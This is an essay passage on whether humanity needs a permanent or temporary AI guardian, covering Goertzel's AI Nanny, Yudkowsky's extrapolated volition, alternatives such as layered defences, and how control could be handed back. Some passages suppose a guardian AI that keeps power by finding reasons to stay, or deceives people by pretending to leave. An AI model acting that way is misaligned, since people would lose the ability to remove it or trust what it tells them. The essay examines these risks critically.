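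One reader objects that the Culture's people need the Minds to protect them from anyone who wants to seize power, which is close to what Yudkowsky argued in 2001. Another points out that people would not all grow at the same rate. Out of six billion people, somebody would want to become a Mind at once, and would then overshadow everyone else just as a machine would. An AI could hold that person back, but the reader thinks restricting one person's intelligence because others are not ready for it would be an odd moral stance.

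A guardian that only prevented catastrophes would take away much less than the Minds do. People would still have to cure their own diseases, settle their own quarrels and write their own books. They would know that they could not destroy themselves, so their survival would not be entirely their own achievement, but their other achievements would still be theirs, just as a climber who uses a safety rope still climbs the mountain. The loss would be greater if the guardian also did everyone's work, or if people stopped attempting difficult things because it could do them better. People still play chess long after computers became unbeatable at it, though Yudkowsky would reply that chess is only a game, and that people also need challenges with lasting consequences.

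Living under a permanent guardian, restraining themselves, or depending on a class of enhanced custodians would cost people different things:

| | Permanent guardian | Universal self-restraint | Guardian class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | Nobody can do what it forbids | People could cause a catastrophe but never would | Ordinary people cannot do what the class forbids |
| Privacy | The guardian watches everyone | Perhaps a narrow test of each mind | The class watches everyone, and its members watch one another |
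| Character | Can stay as it is | A fixed refusal, and perhaps a calmer temper | Members lose some friendship and spontaneity |
| Self-government | No vote can change the permanent rules | People can change everything except the refusal | Ordinary people depend on minds they may not understand |
| Equality | Everyone lives beside one far greater mind | Survives if everyone changes together | Lost, perhaps including equal moral status |

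## Could people be safe with no overseer at all?

A guardian, a class of custodians and universal self-restraint would each require people to give something up, because each works by watching people or changing them. Some writers would rather change the world around people, so that anyone who wanted to kill billions would lack the means. People could then keep their privacy and their vote, and even those with bad tempers would not have to change.

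In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) builds on his earlier point that a technology's danger depends on what surrounds it. He asks how well a civilization supplies safety, as an economist might ask about housing. By that measure the last four centuries went well, since violence between people fell even as individuals became far more able to do damage. Perhaps this happened because norms and institutions improved faster than that ability grew.

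But a good record can't reveal dangers nobody has discovered yet. In his earlier notes, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain under a thin protective coat. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break up carbon dioxide and keep burning using its oxygen, so a chemist who made a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. If he is right, the planet's long peaceful history would show only that its people knew little chemistry. Billions of years without a natural fire would not be much comfort either, because a chemist who understood magnesium could start one deliberately.

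### Defences that outpace attack

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up inventions that protect more than they harm, and to prefer those that need no central authority. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, argues that these aims support each other because free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, he argues, people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who then stays in charge for good.

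His example is a pandemic in 2042. Pocket testers can detect the new virus from a single breath, and instructions for making a vaccine in any modern hospital are due within weeks. Most people do nothing except breathe filtered air. About 60 per cent wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Two months later the disease is gone, although it might have been five times worse than Covid.

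An epidemic grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. If a virus would normally spread from each person to six others, filters that cut transmission by 70 per cent would lower that number to 1.8. If 60 per cent of people then took precautions that cut their own transmission by 80 per cent, it would fall to about 0.94, and each release of the virus would cause about 16 infections before dying out. If all 8,000 people in Bostrom's rough estimate of the apocalyptic residual released it once, about 125,000 people would catch it. That would be a terrible crime, but civilization would survive, and nobody would have had to identify the 8,000 or improve their characters.

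The weakness is that attackers can choose their weapon. With the same filters and masks, each person infected with a virus twice as contagious would still infect almost two others. Nielsen also fears "dominant recipes for ruin", his term for cheap, easy methods of destruction that no defence can stop. He finds a recipe for a black hole implausible, but is less willing to rule out self-replicating machines that consume everything around them, since early life did something similar. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to stop the research that leads to it.

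Where defences are possible, they may come too late. Speeding up all research, as some optimists want, so that an antidote soon follows each new weapon, helps only if the list of possible weapons runs out. Suppose a new weapon appears every 50 years, the defence takes another five, and each undefended year carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. Over 1,000 years, people would spend 100 years undefended and have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. If all research went twice as fast, each gap would last two and a half years, but weapons would appear every 25 years, so people would still be undefended for 100 years. If there were only 20 weapons to discover, doubling the speed would raise the chance of surviving them all to about 60 per cent. Speeding up only the defences would help in either case.

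Somebody also has to pay for them. A market works well when the buyer bears the risk and can see it. Nielsen contrasts two products that turned out to be dangerous. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year. Passengers could see the danger, sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. CFCs replaced ammonia in refrigerators because leaking ammonia sometimes killed people, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer. It took decades to understand the damage and an international treaty to stop it.

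Defence against a plague is more like the second case, because a filter protects strangers as well as its owner, and nobody notices when it prevents an epidemic. Nielsen (2023) observes in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that markets often undersupply safety for this reason, and that Buterin's first essay on the subject did not say how to correct them. Buterin has since suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it for an attack, which would give them a reason to secure it. Nielsen considers a tax on dangerous technology, but setting the rate would be very hard. Three successive American administrations put the social cost of a tonne of carbon at roughly $50, less than $10 and more than $200, even though carbon emissions are much easier to measure than the chance that a discovery will eventually kill everyone.

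### Keeping dangerous capability scarce

Another possibility is to let the weapons exist but keep them out of most people's reach. Some natural barriers already help. Amateurs can't build nuclear bombs because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, not because the energy is too expensive. Nielsen calculates that if electricity could be turned efficiently into a nuclear explosion, a kiloton would cost only about $50,000.

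Biology has fewer natural bottlenecks. Anyone can send a list of DNA bases to a company and receive the DNA by post. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who do roughly 80 per cent of this work, voluntarily check their customers and compare orders against a database of regulated pathogens. A careful attacker would order from a company outside the consortium. Nielsen adds that even the consortium's screening is easy to evade, because it looks for sequences similar to known pathogens. Small groups may eventually be able to build their own synthesis machines.

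A person with the right DNA must still know what to do with it. In a randomized trial reported by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with language models and some with only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others. This is mildly reassuring, but the percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its models also dated from mid-2025, and it tested novices, whereas Sotos worried about people who already have the skills.

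Ćirković thinks Bostrom gave up too quickly on controlling technology at its source. He would rather look inside Bostrom's urn of inventions, find the black balls and leave them there. He proposes mapping which possible technologies lead to which others, like the "tech trees" in strategy games. Some people say the task is too complicated. Ćirković replies that a modern car has tens of thousands of parts, yet a good mechanic can find the fault without knowing every one, because she has a rough picture of how they fit together.

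Making such a map is harder than the comparison with a mechanic suggests. A mechanic can draw on the thousands of broken cars that she and others have repaired, but nobody has examined even one civilization that destroyed itself. An accurate map would also be extremely useful to an attacker. Nielsen cites a warning from the biologist Kevin Esvelt about researchers who wanted to find animal viruses capable of causing pandemics, publish their genomes and rank them by threat.

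Keeping such a map secret would only move the danger to the people allowed to read it. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation. If the FBI was right, the government had trained the attacker and given him the anthrax for biodefence research.

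### Everyone watching everyone

The urban theorist Jane Jacobs argued in 1961 that streets are safe partly because many different people watch them, notice when something is wrong and step in. Nielsen connects her idea with David Brin's book *The Transparent Society* and with "sousveillance", Steve Mann's word for watching done by individuals instead of powerful institutions. In the extreme case, everyone could watch everyone else, including the police and the government, and oversight would be ongoing but not external.

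Many amateur watchers could together be very reliable. If each had a one-in-five chance of recognising an attack in preparation, and they judged independently, 51 people watching each of the 8,000 attackers would miss an average of only 0.09 of them. But they would also report innocent people. If each watcher had a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a particular neighbour in a given year, a world of eight billion people with 51 watchers each would produce about 400 million false reports a year. Investigating those reports and deciding whom to stop would take something much like a police force.

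The watchers might also all miss the same thing. Nielsen imagines a nineteenth-century military leader visiting the Manhattan Project. He could tell from the secrecy and expense that it was important, but he would know only the physics of his time, so he could not work out why anyone would process so much uranium. Like Bostrom's panels of random citizens, a neighbourhood would miss whatever none of its members understood.

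Equal access to information would not make people equally powerful either. Nielsen says power goes to those best able to understand what they see and act on it. A government with a million analysts would learn far more from watching a shopkeeper than he would from watching the government. Ordinary people can also be cruel when they act. In a passage Nielsen quotes, Buterin notes that mob justice is the usual example of decentralized government going wrong. People would also lose their privacy, and Nielsen thinks there would have been no Copernicus or Galileo without privacy.

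Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance radicalises people and the growing danger then seems to justify more surveillance. He wants researchers to find out which experiences lead someone to join the apocalyptic residual. Totalitarianism might do so, he says, by leading some people to share the regime's contempt for life, and by leaving others so disappointed by what they have seen that they lose all sympathy for humanity. He suspects the second group would be easier to win back, because their hatred of the regime shows they still have some moral sense.

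This is a reasonable programme of research, but it has few results so far, and Ćirković's most detailed case comes from a novel. In that novel, Ye Wenjie's chief ally is an American billionaire who reached the same conclusion through radical environmentalism, so ending tyranny would not have stopped him. Whatever the causes are, the programme would achieve much more in a world with good defences. Halving the residual barely helps when one attacker can kill everyone, but it would prevent half of the infections if each attack infected only about 16 people.

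### Living far apart

Ćirković considers settling space the strongest general protection against almost every catastrophe, though he admits it will not happen soon. Researchers could also test risky inventions far from anyone they might hurt.

With dispersal, unlike the other mechanisms, humanity could probably last indefinitely even if no settlement ever became safer. On a single planet, any constant risk of destruction eventually leads to catastrophe. Suppose that each settlement has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself, and so lasts about 1,000 years on average, and that it founds a new settlement about every 500 years while it survives. If settlements fail independently, the chance that a civilization starting with n of them ever dies out is (0.1/0.2)ⁿ. That chance is 50 per cent for a single settlement and about one in 1,000 for ten.

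The formula assumes there is always room for another settlement. Room would eventually run out, but survivors could resettle worlds that others had ruined.

Dispersal would be a grim sort of safety, because every settlement would still destroy itself sooner or later, killing the people who lived there. It would protect the species, but most people also want protection for themselves and their children. It also wouldn't help victims trapped inside a cruel society with perfect defences.

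Safety through distance also depends on disasters staying where they begin. A virus can't cross space without a ship, so quarantine might contain it, but a self-replicating weapon could build its own ships, and a dangerous idea or a malicious program could travel by radio at the speed of light. If any settlement could launch something that consumed the rest, each new one would add to the danger, and Yudkowsky's argument about turning over cards would apply again. Distance therefore helps only while attacking from far away remains harder than defending.

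### Are built-in limits an overseer under another name?

A machine could contain its own limits. For instance, a DNA synthesizer might be unable to make smallpox, no matter who used it. In Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*, which Ćirković discusses, "tech locks" keep each community at the level of technology that suits its way of life. One group can crossbreed maize but not splice its genes. Such locks need no police in the laboratory, but they still prevent people from doing what they want.

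Two questions help to decide whether such a limit is really an overseer. Does anything use judgement about what people may do? And can anyone change the rules? If both answers are no, the limit is an obstacle, much like a law of physics. If either is yes, someone or something may have power over people, and they need to know how far that power extends.

| Arrangement | Does anything exercise judgement? | Can anyone change the rules? | Is it an overseer? |
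|---|---|---|---|
| Physics that makes a weapon impossible | No | No | No |
| Air filters in every building | No | Owners can change their own filters | No |
| A synthesizer with a permanent list of forbidden sequences | No, it only compares | No | No, but its designers' orders stay in force |
| A synthesizer whose list somebody updates | Yes, whoever updates it | Yes | Yes |
| A sealed machine that works out what its user intends | Yes | No | Yes, and nobody can correct it |
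| Everyone watching everyone | Yes, everyone | Yes, together | Yes, but not an external one |

The two lists show why built-in limits are hard to get right. A permanent list gives nobody continuing power, but it soon goes out of date. If the number of known dangerous sequences doubled every 20 years, a list that was complete today would cover only about 3 per cent of them after a century. Updating the list would solve that problem, but whoever controlled the updates could also forbid a useful medicine or a rival's research. The sealed machine could detect new dangers on its own, but it would itself be a guardian, even though it would fit on a laboratory bench.

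Buterin suggests a limit on AI that falls between a permanent guardian and no overseer at all. The objection he found most convincing was that superintelligent AI might arrive within a few years, before anyone had built enough defences. If ordinary liability proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that let it run only if three international bodies all signed a permission every week. The permission would cover every machine or none, so the signers could not use it to punish one company or country.

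This is an overseer by the test above, because the signers have to judge whether it is safe to continue. But it is much less frightening than the God Machine. It reads nobody's thoughts, leaves home computers alone and can only halt the world's largest computers. That power is crude, though, since any one of the three bodies could cause a halt by refusing to sign. If each failed to sign by accident in one week out of 1,000, there would be an unplanned halt about every six years.

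Some other limits act only after harm has begun. Nielsen describes a proposal for synthesis companies to keep encrypted records of their orders. If a new disease appeared, an independent authority could unlock the matching record to find out who ordered the DNA. This would protect customers' privacy and deter people who fear prison. But it would not deter Bostrom's residual, and the disease would already be spreading by the time the authority unlocked the record.

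### Several weak protections together

Nielsen recommends defence in several layers, since any one layer will sometimes fail. Suppose each of the 8,000 members of the residual attempts one attack in their lifetime. If limits on materials stop 90 per cent of the attempts, neighbours catch 90 per cent of the rest, and filters and vaccines contain 99 per cent of the outbreaks that remain, only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. That is still an average of 0.8 catastrophes in a lifetime, with about a 55 per cent chance of at least one.

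If each layer let through only a tenth as many, the average would fall to 0.0008 catastrophes per lifetime. If the same risk recurred every 80 years, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. This would not require people to be more trustworthy than they are now, or anyone but their neighbours to watch them.

That result depends on the layers failing independently, and a clever attacker would try to make them all fail together. She would look for a pathogen that was missing from every list, could be developed under the guise of ordinary work, and spread in a way that filters did not stop. A single discovery might give her all three. Better defences would make such a discovery rarer, but nobody knows how rare. Nielsen himself expects that a lasting solution will probably require more and better surveillance. He calls surveillance an idea of last resort, and hopes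 that cryptography and a separation of powers could make it compatible with a free society.

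## How could a guardian hand over, and how would anyone know the time had come?

Good defences or better people might one day make a guardian unnecessary, but that alone would not remove it. Somebody would have to recognise that it was no longer needed, and its designers would need to have built in a way for it to step down.

### A nanny with a 200-year term

The most detailed plan for a temporary guardian comes from Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He expects a "Singularity", an upheaval brought on by minds far more intelligent than ours, and wants to hold it back until people know how to make it go well. His AI Nanny would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and control a vast number of robots, as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes.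 He would give it these goals:

- Keep its original goals.
- Avoid changing its own intelligence rapidly.
- Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
- Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food and housing.
- Prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to achieve its other goals.
- Avoid actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
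- Listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals.

Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, bases the argument for a temporary AI Nanny on four factual premises and one about values. First, nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology. Second, as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. Third, as it advances, people become less able to monitor what others are developing. Fourth, a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI with a predictably high chance of bringing about a good Singularity. The premise about values is that permanent or very long limits on new technology are undesirable, which is why the Nanny's term is limited. Goertzel also considers a Nanny that would hold the Singularity back forever.

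Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away. But his Nanny would hand control to a more powerful AI, not to the people it had looked after. Nothing in its goals requires people to have become kinder or more careful by then. The 200-year delay is for research, so that people can learn how to build the next AI. Goertzel hopes that some copies of himself will eventually merge with very powerful AIs while others stay much as he is now, so the new ruler might be partly human. He says he has no idea what will happen, and that the point of the delay is to find out what is possible.

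He also compares the Nanny to a government, which he considers offensive but necessary because of the worse side of human nature. This comparison fits his premises better but undermines the 200-year term. Governments do not plan to leave once their citizens grow up, because new citizens keep arriving with the same nature.

The Nanny's goals could conflict when the handover is due. If 80 per cent of people opposed the handover in year 200, the Nanny would have to miss its deadline or defy a strong majority, and Goertzel does not say which it should do. It would also have spent two centuries suppressing AIs more intelligent than itself, even though researchers would have needed to learn enough about such AIs to build a safe one.

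Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI, according to GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*. For example, the Nanny has to determine what most people would oppose and when its critics are right about its goals. Designers who could solve those problems might be able to build the final AI directly. Goertzel replies that keeping an AI's goals stable is much harder when it radically rewrites itself, which the Nanny would not do. That difference is real, but it removes only one of the problems. A commenter in the forum thread *[Link] Ben Goertzel* thinks a temporary cap on intelligence is a good safeguard during development and testing, but makes little sense for an AI that already has full control of the world.

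### Asking what humanity would want

Yudkowsky's 2004 plan, coherent extrapolated volition, has no fixed end date. An AI following it would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agreed. In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him.

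People's idealized wishes would therefore determine whether any guardian remained. Those wishes might be for a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all, in which case the system would shut itself down. In a mailing-list post from the same year, Yudkowsky says that humanity's volition would itself determine what the AI's code should be, rather than being something outside the AI that it tried to satisfy.

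Yudkowsky expects control to pass to direct voting as people mature. Suppose voters in 2300 want to publish the recipe for every known pathogen. If the AI predicts that the result would later horrify them, its prediction can outweigh their vote. By 2900, voters might understand the danger so well that their votes always matched the AI's predictions. The AI would then have nothing to overrule, and nobody would have needed to choose a date for the handover.

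The weakness is that the AI judges how far people's decisions differ from what they would want on reflection. If it misunderstood them, it would mistake their protests for immaturity. Yudkowsky also guesses that the AI would harm people by arguing with them or showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. Withholding its arguments and reasoning might keep people from depending on the AI, but it would also make the AI's mistakes harder to find.

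Yudkowsky suggests that before the AI starts, a "Last Judge" could look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could refuse to go ahead, but they could not steer the result towards what they personally preferred. He doubts that even this is simple, because an American from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be so shocked by interracial marriage that he would reject a future without slavery. Someone judging whether distant descendants were ready to live without a guardian could likewise mistake their moral progress for decay.

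Humanity's idealized wishes might also favour keeping a guardian forever. Yudkowsky guesses that the first successor to his plan would contain a bill of rights, and that these rights might bind every later system even if people changed their minds. He also admits that if 80 per cent of people were selfish even on reflection, they might vote to let anyone with a computer create and torture innocent minds.

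His original rules required less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which could make a guardian hard to replace once people had one. Within two days he had decided that such rules would make the system too hard to change if they applied from the start.

### A long reflection

Ord and MacAskill propose a "long reflection", in which people who were already safe from catastrophe would take as long as they needed, perhaps centuries, to consider what kind of future was worth having before they did anything irreversible. Yudkowsky's AI would try to predict where such a debate might end, whereas in a long reflection people would hold the debate themselves, so those who changed their minds would know why.

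But the long reflection assumes the safety that a guardian is supposed to provide. If people needed a guardian while they reflected, they would have to debate its future under its watch. Agreement about ethics would not show that everyone was safe, either, because 8,000 people might still want to destroy the world even if philosophers settled every moral question to general satisfaction.

### The ring of Gyges

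Whoever decides about the handover will want to know how people would act without a guardian, but their behaviour under one is poor evidence. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story known as the ring of Gyges, in which a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible. He seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon argues that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one.

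He may be wrong, and Socrates spends much of the dialogue arguing that justice is worth having for its own sake. But a guardian has the opposite effect to the ring, making everyone visible all the time, so the trustworthy and the dangerous would have identical records, like the two technicians at the same bench.

Glaucon adds that to find out whether a man loves justice itself, we would have to take away every reward for it, even his good reputation. For people who hoped to outgrow their guardian, its earlier departure would be a great reward for behaving well. A woman who planned to release a plague on the day the guardian left would have as much reason as anyone to behave well until then.

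The shepherd's ring let him escape punishment, but not kill everybody. A real test of whether people could live without a guardian would have to give them both powers, and if they failed, there might be nobody left to learn from the result.

A guardian might try to avoid this by announcing its departure, staying hidden, and stopping anyone who then attempted a catastrophe. But cautious fanatics would suspect a trick and wait, and the first attack that failed without explanation might reveal that the guardian was still there. People who knew it had deceived them would have little reason to believe it when it really left. Some might then behave well for centuries only because they thought it was still watching.

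### By date, test, vote or the guardian's own judgement

A fixed end date stops a guardian that works as designed from repeatedly finding reasons to stay. But the date is likely to fall before people are ready or long after. Suppose they will become ready within the next 1,000 years, with every year equally likely. A 200-year term would then have an 80 per cent chance of being too short. A 900-year term would reduce that chance to 10 per cent, but would keep the guardian in power about 400 years too long on average.

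Goertzel calls his 200-year term somewhat arbitrary. If people learned how to build a good successor after 20 years, he would have them wait the other 180, since life under the Nanny would be pleasant. But if the Nanny had a one-in-10,000 chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of such a failure during the wait would be about 1.8 per cent. If nobody had solved the problem after 200 years, he suggests launching the Nanny again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. People who did this whenever they felt unready might never stop. Handing over too early would favour anyone able to wait for the date, such as a fanatic with a hidden recipe or a government that had prepared to seize power that day.

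The guardian could instead leave when people passed a test of their motives and judgement. The likely error is to measure something that only resembles trustworthiness, especially once parents start training their children to pass. The people who write and mark the test would benefit most, because they would decide when control of the world changes hands. Repeating the test also makes it more likely that an unready population passes by luck. If it had a 5 per cent chance each time and took the test every ten years, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in a century. Requiring several passes in a row would help, but not if the same flaw in the test let people through every time.

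A vote would give people a say in how they live, but it would reveal little about the most dangerous of them. If 99.9 per cent of eight billion people wanted the guardian to go and sincerely promised to behave, eight million would remain, and any of them who wanted to destroy the world could vote with the majority. Voters who had never experienced a catastrophe might also underestimate the danger, just as parents who have never seen measles may wonder why their children need the vaccine. Or they might keep a guardian they no longer needed because life with it was comfortable. The people it restrained would benefit if it left too early, and anyone who owed it their power or status would benefit if it stayed too long.

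The guardian would know more than any voter or examiner. But if its designers had told it only to prevent catastrophes, it would count leaving too early as a failure and see nothing wrong with staying too long. It would therefore tend to stay, even if it had no desire for power. A faulty guardian that did want power could give the same explanation for staying, and people who relied on it for information would find it hard to tell the difference.

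Requiring a test, a vote and the guardian's agreement together seems better than relying on any one of them, because people can try again after a mistaken refusal but may not survive a mistaken approval. If each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unready population, and their errors were independent, all three would do so only once in 1,000 times. But if each had an 80 per cent chance of approving a ready population, all three would approve it only about half the time. The errors would not in fact be independent, because the voters and examiners would have learned much of what they knew about the danger from the guardian. Under this arrangement, a fixed date could be useful as a deadline for the next review.

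### Giving power back in stages

Yudkowsky's general safety rule is to trust nothing until you have seen it work better than you do. A guardian that followed this rule would keep each task until people had shown that they could do it better. It could start with freedoms that endangered nobody and leave the greatest dangers until last:

| What people regain | Example | Worst likely result | What the guardian could learn |
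|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless freedoms | Private conversations | Some embarrassment and gossip | Very little |
| Small risks | Their own police and courts | Murders the guardian would have prevented | Whether they can control ordinary crime |
| Large but recoverable risks | Weapons that can destroy a town | Many deaths, but civilization survives | How they use great power |
| Irrecoverable risks | A pathogen that nobody can stop | Extinction | Nothing, without risking everyone |

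Restoring harmless freedoms early would be worthwhile even though the guardian would learn little from it. People would regain some control over their lives, and they would be better off even if the handover stopped there. The guardian would learn more by letting people take small risks again, because they would make mistakes and it could see whether they learned from them.

Large but recoverable risks would provide better evidence, but many people would die. Suppose that one person in a million would, during an 80-year life, use a weapon that killed 10,000 people. In a population of eight billion, there would be about 100 attacks and a million deaths a year, about as many as now die on the world's roads. Civilization could survive that, and the guardian would soon know that people weren't ready. But most of the victims would probably never have agreed to take part in the experiment.

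Even if nobody used such a weapon, the result could be misleading. Someone who wants everyone dead would wait, because destroying a town would expose him and delay the handover of anything worse. The people who most want extinction might therefore behave perfectly until the last stage, and the trial would be better at finding people who hate their neighbours than at finding them.

There is no safe way to gather evidence for the final stage. The only direct test of whether people would release an unstoppable pathogen is to give them the power to do it. The guardian could first give that power to a small group, such as a committee of custodians, but that group could also cause the catastrophe. Even after a long trial without incident, people would know less than they needed to. Letting people build unbreakable walls would be just as hard to undo.

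People could shrink this stage by improving their defences. If they developed a vaccine that worked against a whole family of viruses and could reach everyone in a week, an attack with one of those viruses would become a recoverable risk, and the guardian could hand over responsibility for it. This seems more promising than giving people increasingly dangerous powers to see how they behave.

Humanity may never be able to recover from some kinds of disaster, and the guardian could stay permanently to prevent only those. People would regain most of their freedom but perhaps not much privacy, since the guardian might still have to monitor every home.

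### Would people forget how to live without it?

People who never handle danger may never learn how. After 200 years under a guardian, nobody alive would have stopped an epidemic or talked two governments out of a war. They might know from history how their ancestors did it, but these skills also take practice. The longer the guardian stayed to let people mature, the less practice they might have when it left.

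Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe a similar problem with AI in general. As machines make more decisions, they become harder to replace, even if they no longer do what people want. Goertzel's Nanny would be especially hard to give up because it would also help to end disease and scarcity and would run much of the world's machinery. A guardian that only stopped catastrophes and left people to grow their own food and make their own laws would be much easier to do without. Yudkowsky likewise guesses that people would want his AI to provide emergency first aid and leave humanity's work to people.

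People under a guardian could also rehearse epidemics in simulations, much as pilots who usually let the autopilot fly rehearse engine failures. The guardian could let them manage real outbreaks of mild diseases and step in only if they were about to lose control. Such practice would teach skill and careful habits but do little to reform someone who wanted the outbreak to spread.

Comparing humanity to a child learning to cross the road is misleading. A nanny knows roughly when a child will be ready because she has seen other children grow up, but nobody has seen another species do it. Humanity also always includes new people who have to learn everything from the beginning, so it is more like a school that takes in new pupils every year than like a single child.

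Parents do not require an eighteen-year-old to prove that she will never kill anyone. They can let her go because most people manage well enough, and because the police and her neighbours will still be there if she does not. When the guardian of a whole world leaves, there may be nobody else to turn to, so people would have to meet a much stricter standard.

People who wanted to stay in charge have also used the comparison. After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations described the inhabitants of former German and Ottoman territories as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and placed them under the tutelage of "advanced nations". South Africa received South West Africa, now Namibia, on these terms and ruled it until 1990, decades after the League had ceased to exist. South Africa gained land, minerals and power by staying, so it was a poor judge of whether the Namibians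 were ready for independence. An AI guardian might want none of those things, but people would still be wise to agree on the conditions for its departure before it took over, and to let someone other than the guardian judge whether they had met those conditions.
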